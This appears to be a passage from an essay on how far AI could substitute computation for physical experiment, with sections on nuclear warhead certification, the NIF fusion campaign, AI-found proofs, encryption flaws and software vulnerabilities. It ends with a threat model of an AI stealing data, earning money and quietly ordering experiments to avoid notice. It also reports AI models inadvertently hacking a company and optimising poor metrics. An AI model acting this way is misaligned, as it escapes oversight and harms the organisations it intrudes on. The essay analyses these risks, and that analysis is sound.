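In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which became NNSA's principal way of judging warheads. Eardley (2005) described it in a study for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. Analysts identify "gates", conditions that a weapon must meet at each critical stage in order to work. For each gate they compare two numbers:

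confidence ratio = M ÷ U,

where the margin M is the gap between the expected performance and the minimum needed, and U is the uncertainty in that gap.

Suppose a bridge has to carry 40 tonnes and engineers expect it to carry 46, a margin of 6. Weak steel could reduce its strength by 3 tonnes and bad welds by 4. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5 tonnes. The ratio of the margin to this combined uncertainty is 1.2, so the bridge should hold. If one bad batch of metal would cause both errors, they add up to 7 tonnes. The ratio is then 0.86, and the engineers should close the bridge to heavy lorries.

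Engineers can raise the ratio by measuring the steel, which reduces U, or by building a stronger bridge, which increases M. Bostrom's imagined superintelligence would increase M, because it picks designs that tolerate errors. But U includes only the doubts that somebody has thought of, so a bridge can have an excellent ratio and still collapse from rust that nobody suspected.

In a 2009 review for Congress, the National Research Council called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories hadn't identified all the gates and margins and needed better ways to combine uncertainties. The method still depends on expert judgement, especially that of weapon designers, and a designer who was 30 at the time of the last test is now 64.

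### Warheads that nobody has exploded

A new design is harder to vouch for without a test. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had left out a nuclear reaction that raised the yield. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Today's simulation codes are far better, partly because of that test and the hundreds that followed.

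In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) proposed a "reliable replacement warhead", and Congress asked the National Research Council whether quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) could make a return to testing less likely. The council answered that a new warhead could in principle be certified without a test if its design were sufficiently "close" to tested ones. It told the laboratories to justify in detail any use of old test data and to look for ways to measure closeness. Congress stopped funding the project before the warhead was built.

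Supporters argued that a new warhead could have larger margins than the old ones, which Cold War designers had made as light and compact as possible. France's experience offers some support for certifying warheads without tests. France brought new warheads into service in 2009 and 2016 without exploding them, though it had tried out the underlying design concept in its final tests of 1995 and 1996.

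Opponents replied that the old warheads had a record of working, and that doubts about a new one could create pressure for the tests it was meant to avoid. It is also hard to judge how close a new design is to a tested one. Ten small changes to a design make 45 pairs of changes, and any pair might interact in a way that neither change would reveal alone. The French case suggests that a government can be satisfied with a design that differs only slightly from a tested one, but it doesn't show that the government is right, since France hasn't exploded the new warheads.

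The need for tests also depends on how certain the owner wants to be that the weapon will work. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was of a design that had never been fully tested, and South Africa built six bombs without a known full test. The United States wants to be nearly certain that thousands of warheads will work. An attacker who would accept a good chance that a few crude bombs will work could manage with much less evidence.

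#### Official statements since 2025

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that the Department of Energy constantly tests them without nuclear explosions. They add that later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary didn't clarify the order. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

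Budget documents suggest that the United States is in no hurry to resume explosive nuclear tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) budget request for fiscal 2027 has no line for nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). But the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists testing policy among the issues before Congress.

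NNSA's priorities have moved towards building weapons. Williams (2026), the agency's head, told a House committee in April that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on production. In May 2025, the agency finished the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early. The B61 family dates from the 1960s, so the B61-13 is a variation on a well-tested weapon.

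Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that the specialists he consulted agree that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Their argument holds only if simulation can't replace the data those countries lack. If it could, China, which has carried out 45 known tests, would already have caught up by computing and would gain little from new tests.

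American officials also accuse China of testing in secret. In September 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The agency wanted data from a real explosion even to work out what another country's test would look like. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the alleged Chinese tests.

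### The fusion forecast that failed

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a $3.5 billion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). Its 192 beams heat a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel inside. The goal was ignition, where fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered. This requires the first fusion reactions to heat the fuel enough to cause many more.

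When NIF opened in 2009, many simulations predicted that it would ignite its fuel comfortably. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, the codes drew on measurements from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. Livermore's director expected ignition "relatively shortly after we turn the facility on". Many simulations had also predicted success for Nova, an earlier Livermore laser that never came close to ignition.

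Outside scientists were more cautious. In its *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), the National Research Council judged the codes of the time inadequate for complete three-dimensional calculations. In *NIF Ignition* (2005), another JASON study, Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues thought ignition was possible but unlikely in the first attempts in 2010. They called the design's margin small and highly uncertain, and expected surprises that only experiments would reveal.

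LLNL's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012) lists 84 of the campaign's 86 main milestones as complete. The other two were ignition and limited self-heating. The best shots released about 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than 0.2% of the energy the laser typically delivered.

| Measure | Share of the ignition goal reached by 2012 |
|---|---|
| Compression of the fuel | 85% |
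| Pressure at the centre | About 40% |
| Ignition threshold factor, an overall score | 10% |
| Fusion energy, against 1 megajoule | 0.25% |

The energy was so much further from its goal than the compression because fusion feeds on its own heat. As a rough illustration, suppose each unit of heat produces k further units. The total is then

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k),

which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. A modeller who overestimates k by a factor of less than two would overestimate the total fivefold.

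The team tried to correct the simulations by lowering the simulated X-ray energy by about 15% and adjusting the timing until the simulated capsule moved like the real one. The corrected simulations matched much of the data on the size, shape and temperature of the fuel's hot centre. But they typically still put its density at twice the real value and predicted several times too much fusion energy. In late 2011 Steven Koonin, who had led the government's reviews, said that the best shots gave only 20% of the predicted energy even after such adjustments, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*.

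The following July, a federal review, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), concluded that the codes were of limited use in choosing the next experiments. The reviewers thought ignition highly unlikely that year. Several were optimistic about the next few years, but ignition took ten.

### What the simulations had missed

Measurements during the campaign pointed to several causes. The X-rays pushed the capsule less strongly and less evenly than expected, and material from its shell mixed into the fuel too early and cooled it.

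In a 2016 analysis, Clark and colleagues showed how much each flaw mattered by simulating a shot from March 2012 with different flaws included. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces part of that analysis.

| Flaws in the simulation | Simulated fusion output ÷ measured output |
|---|---|
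| None | 79 |
| Rough capsule surface only | 16 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 9 |
| Membrane holding the capsule only | 5 |
| All of these, in two dimensions | 2.6 |
| All of these, in three dimensions | 1.4 |

The largest cause was the extremely thin membrane that held the capsule in place. When the simulations included every flaw, they came close to the real result. But Clark and colleagues already knew that result when they ran the simulations, so the match shows that they could explain the shot with the code, not that anyone could have forecast it.

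Reducing one flaw could leave another as the main cause of lost output. In a 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, the membrane reduced the output fivefold, compared with fifteenfold in the earlier shot, but uneven X-rays reduced it twentyfold, up from eightfold.

For years nobody knew whether the remaining flaws could be fixed. At the end of the campaign, expert reviewers found too many uncertainties to say whether NIF's approach would ever work (Nuclear News, 2013). In 2016 NNSA still described ignition at NIF as a question of "if" and not "when", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

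Progress came from alternating simulation with experiment. The new pulse produced clear self-heating in 2013. Diamond capsules and changes to the cylinder helped in 2017, and larger capsules followed. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. Results varied widely when the team repeated it, because of small differences between capsules and in how the laser fired. The designers then used a more powerful pulse and a slightly thicker capsule, which tolerated defects better. On 5 December 2022, 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

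### A forecast corrected by experiments

This time a forecast was close to the result. A group at Livermore had built a model that learned from earlier shots how real results differed from the simulations. Kustowski and colleagues describe how it worked.

The group ran about 30,000 simulations with different combinations of flaws and trained a neural network to imitate them. It needed the faster network because finding the flaws that could explain a real shot took about a million trial calculations, far too many for the original code. The group did this for the August 2021 shot and its repeats, and from the results estimated how much the flaws vary from one shot to the next. It then ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to match them, and calculated how the new design would perform with the same range of flaws.

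A few days before the December shot, the group gave the laboratory's leaders an estimated 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design, according to LLNL. It expected the shot to release two to three times the energy of the 2021 record, and the shot released 2.3 times as much. Kustowski and colleagues later put the chances at 48% and 7%.

The published evaluation, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), puts the probability much higher, at "greater than 70%", and describes the prediction as made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact figure as 74% and reports that later changes to the model's physics had raised it from 50%. The forecast available in December 2022 was therefore about 50%, and the higher figure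 seems to come from a revised model applied to a shot whose outcome its makers already knew.

A single shot can't disprove a forecast of even odds, and Kelli Humbird, who worked on the model, said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Later shots with the same laser energy are better evidence. Kustowski and colleagues report that these also matched the model's predictions, though they were judging their own work.

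The forecast drew on very few of the most relevant experiments. The slides list only four shots in the part of the model that describes variation: the August 2021 shot and three repeats. This is good evidence that simulation can make a small amount of data much more useful, as it did for the racing drone Swift. But those four shots closely resembled the one the group wanted to predict, and reaching a design worth repeating had taken more than a decade of experiments.

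### How far the comparison goes

In 2012 Christopher Deeney, then a senior NNSA official, admitted that the fusion codes had been wrong. He said this raised no immediate concern about the stockpile, because the weapon codes could be checked against the large number of past nuclear tests (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, Physics Today, 2012).

His explanation is plausible, but he had an obvious interest in reassuring people. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* had warned in 2010 that continued failure to reach ignition could eventually reduce NNSA's confidence in the data it uses to certify warheads. The fusion codes had also drawn on data from bomb tests, but this wasn't enough because the laser was crushing a tiny capsule under conditions that no laboratory had reached. Kirk Levedahl, who managed the programme for the Department of Energy, told Science News that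 everyone knew it was "an extrapolation beyond what we believed we could extrapolate to".

NIF now supplies some of the missing data. *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (Gibson, 2025) reports that a team led by Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, achieved ignition there in 2025 in an experiment designed to support further research. Scientists use the extreme conditions ignition creates to study physics that matters for the stockpile.

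A more capable AI could probably have avoided some of the failure. The designers knew about the membrane, and with enough computing power an AI might have simulated its effect in three dimensions before the first shot. It could also have taken the outside warnings more seriously. Without any NIF shots to learn from, Hammer and colleagues made a better forecast than the laboratory's leaders, mainly because they took into account how small the margin was.

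Other errors would have been harder to find by reasoning alone. The calculations of how laser light turns into X-rays relied on incomplete models, and the team needed measurements to correct them. Finding the defects in a particular capsule requires inspecting it. An AI might still have reached ignition with far fewer shots. At about ten full-scale shots a year, reducing the number needed from 120 to 30 would shorten a project from twelve years to three.

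An AI working for a nuclear power would start with that country's test records. The United States conducted 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210. With such an archive and better codes, the AI might safely move further from tested designs than today's laboratories do, although nobody could be sure how far without a test. A newcomer would have to steal an archive or work without one. Stolen records could replace more experiments than better codes would, so the records need protection even if nobody ever tests again.

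## Mathematics, cryptography and software: no physical world to model

Weapons laboratories need test records because their simulation codes describe explosions imperfectly. Mathematicians who check a proof by computer don't have this problem, because the proof consists entirely of steps the computer can check. Similarly, a copy of a program on a test machine is the program itself, just as a chess game a computer plays against itself is a real game. The main limit on what an AI can find out in these fields is therefore computing power.

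Checking also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. The coding agents that tried to predict protein structures gained little from extra attempts because they couldn't tell which answer was best. Proof checkers such as Lean solve that problem for mathematics by accepting a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the rules. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being right, 500 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify.

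People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Suppose a company proves that its electronic lock never opens for a wrong six-digit code. The proof may be correct, but the lock might still open for a five-digit one. The cryptographer Matthew Green raises this problem on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), noting that anyone can verify a complete attack on a cipher by running it. A proof that an attack would be slightly faster than expected is harder to judge, because a human expert often has to check how the theorem is worded.

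### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a host has 50 possible guests and a list of rules such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". Each rule names three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. Checking a particular guest list is quick, but there are about a quadrillion possible lists. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method of solving it needs time of at least

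2^(c × n)

in the worst case, where n is the number of guests and c is some fixed number above zero. Each extra guest would then multiply the work by roughly a fixed factor, however clever the method.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved this false by finding a method whose running time grows roughly as

2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n)).

The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n increases, so for any c, the method runs faster than 2^(c × n) once n is large enough. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

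Anthropic reached the same conclusion independently. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words) in the process. Anthropic's proof also has a Lean version.

Neither model needed any new measurements. But both had learned from a huge amount of human writing, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, some of them from 2026. The result is therefore excellent evidence that existing knowledge can be enough in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about a mind that starts with almost no data.

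The new method also has no practical use so far. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, the fraction in the exponent is 1 for 65,536 guests and still 0.5 for 10⁷⁷ guests. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the version achieving the stated bound does anything cleverer than trying every possibility only if the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (guests and rules, in the example). That number has over 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a problem. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

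The refutation matters more for the argument that hard problems will limit an advanced AI. Many researchers had treated the hypothesis as a safe assumption for over 25 years. Its failure doesn't make other problems easy, and Fortnow notes that it offers no new help in finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. But it does show that expert agreement about what computers can't do is weaker protection than it seemed. However, *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI behind OpenAI's big release of mathematics earlier that month solved under 10% of the problems it received. Being able to check proofs exactly doesn't guarantee that the AI will find them.

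### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption relies on calculations that are easy with a key and extremely slow without one, so a mathematical discovery can weaken it without any experiment. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such discoveries, published in July. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither discovery affected a system in use.

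The next findings were more serious, and the public knows much less about them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI say that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

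The companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They also give no estimate of how much computing an attack would take, which would largely determine who could carry one out. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is imminent. That is a fair reading, but outsiders can't verify what the companies say.

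The US government's notices from 2 December differ on how serious the threat is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". A joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right if, for example, an attack takes too much computing to use on ordinary messages but is still worthwhile for a spy agency that wants to read a few very valuable ones.

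I think the most important detail is that two companies found weaknesses separately. If they found the same ones, which is unclear from the statement, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find them too. Keeping the methods secret would then give defenders some time, but perhaps not much.

### Flaws in software

Someone looking for flaws in a program can run a copy and try many inputs without anyone else seeing the failed attempts. With the same version and settings, the copy responds as the original would. Few simulators of physical systems come close to that accuracy.

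AI has made such searches far more productive. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker's count was slightly lower but still twice the 48,150 it recorded for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI is behind most of what the company is seeing. Part of the increase is because more organisations can now issue the official identification numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws.

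Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck says that this share has been stable, so if the number of recorded flaws doubles, so does the number exploited. Google's researchers, who use a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. That is about two thirds more per month.

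#### Finding is faster than fixing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and open-source developers access to a model good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these figures from the ledger in early November.

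| Entry in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September but only 15 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the ledger understates the project's usefulness because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without appearing there. A later count was also better. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, which is still only about one in eight.

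Some of the findings may not be flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck. Running a program shows what it does, but judging whether that behaviour is dangerous may require someone who knows how people use the program.

AI can help with repairs too. In November OpenAI announced that an automated system had found, confirmed and written patches for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Somebody still has to review such patches, and server owners have to install them. Meanwhile, other people may use AI to find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, which gives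 developers less time to prepare a fix.

#### A program is not a network

An outsider may be able to get most of the programs that run on a company's network, but usually doesn't know which versions the company runs, how its staff have configured them, or which old machines everyone has forgotten. Staff behaviour is also hard to predict, since people click on links, go on holiday and share passwords. Defenders may be watching too, and can change the network if they notice something odd. An attack that works every time on a test machine can therefore fail on the real network.

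An intruder can learn many of these facts during the attack, so not knowing them beforehand makes the attack harder but not impossible. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. An intruder who learns about a live network this way is still measuring the real world, and the defenders may notice each attempt.

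### Is AI research a computing problem?

AI research falls somewhere in between. A researcher can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. The model is the real object, so the researcher doesn't have to simulate friction or weather.

Training a large model can occupy a data centre for months, so researchers try most ideas on small models and extrapolate. A small model is a kind of simulation of the large one, and an idea that helps at a thousandth of the size may do nothing at full size. Faster thinking doesn't remove the wait for training runs, though better thinking may reduce the number needed.

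Researchers also need a trustworthy measure of success. They can easily check whether a program runs faster, but it is much harder to check whether a model has become more honest or whether a research idea is worth a year's work. An AI that optimises a poor measure may find a way to score well without succeeding, as with the aircraft brake that scored perfectly by overflowing a number.

The evidence on how much AI speeds up this work is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. It has found that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles within months. Most of the tasks it uses are software tasks that a computer can score.

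But in a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools on some tasks and without them on others. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the present, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on people's own impressions of a speed-up.

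A laboratory's overall progress also depends on chips and people's decisions, so it may speed up much less than the models improve at individual tasks. AI could be contributing even if the rate of progress stays steady, since progress might otherwise have slowed as the easy ideas ran out. I think the evidence is strong that models are getting better at software tasks, but much weaker that they are speeding up AI progress overall.

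### Could digital skill be decisive on its own?

An AI or a government that could read its rivals' messages and shut down their power stations would be very dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and may benefit from the warning, but it could still be right.

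Overpowering every opponent is much harder. A missile submarine that already has its orders can fire without an internet connection, and a government that suddenly loses its communications might conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. The attacker would have to predict that government's reaction, which is one of the things simulation does worst.

Digital advantages can also disappear. British codebreakers read German U-boat messages for much of 1941, then lost access for about ten months in 1942 after the German navy changed its cipher machine. They regained access largely because British sailors had taken documents from a sinking submarine. Even when the Allies could read the messages, they needed ships and aircraft to fight the U-boats.

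### Using digital skill to get physical data

A stronger argument for concern is that an AI could use its digital skill to get whatever its physical projects lack. It could steal a laboratory's unpublished results, including the failures that papers leave out, or a weapons maker's designs and test records. It could earn money by selling software and then pay commercial laboratories for new measurements, much as GPT-5 planned experiments for Ginkgo's robots to carry out. On this view, the weakness of physical simulation is only a temporary problem for an AI that is good enough at mathematics and software.

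Stealing money or data takes time, and people may notice. In 2016 hackers sent orders to move nearly $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank. Banks stopped most of the transfers, partly because a misspelt name made someone suspicious, and the thieves got away with $81 million. The best archives are also hard to reach, since governments keep many weapons records on isolated networks and some old ones exist only on paper or film. Money doesn't remove the wait between rounds of physical experiments.

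How reassuring this is depends on who the actor is. A government already has money and laboratories, so it may need only the stolen data. An AI acting alone would have more to acquire, but it might attract little attention if it earned its money honestly and ordered ordinary-looking experiments. Even the failed bank robbery raised enough money to measure about 800 protein structures at $100,000 each. But theft can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. If the AI needs to know how a new material behaves after a year of use, somebody has to make the material and test it.
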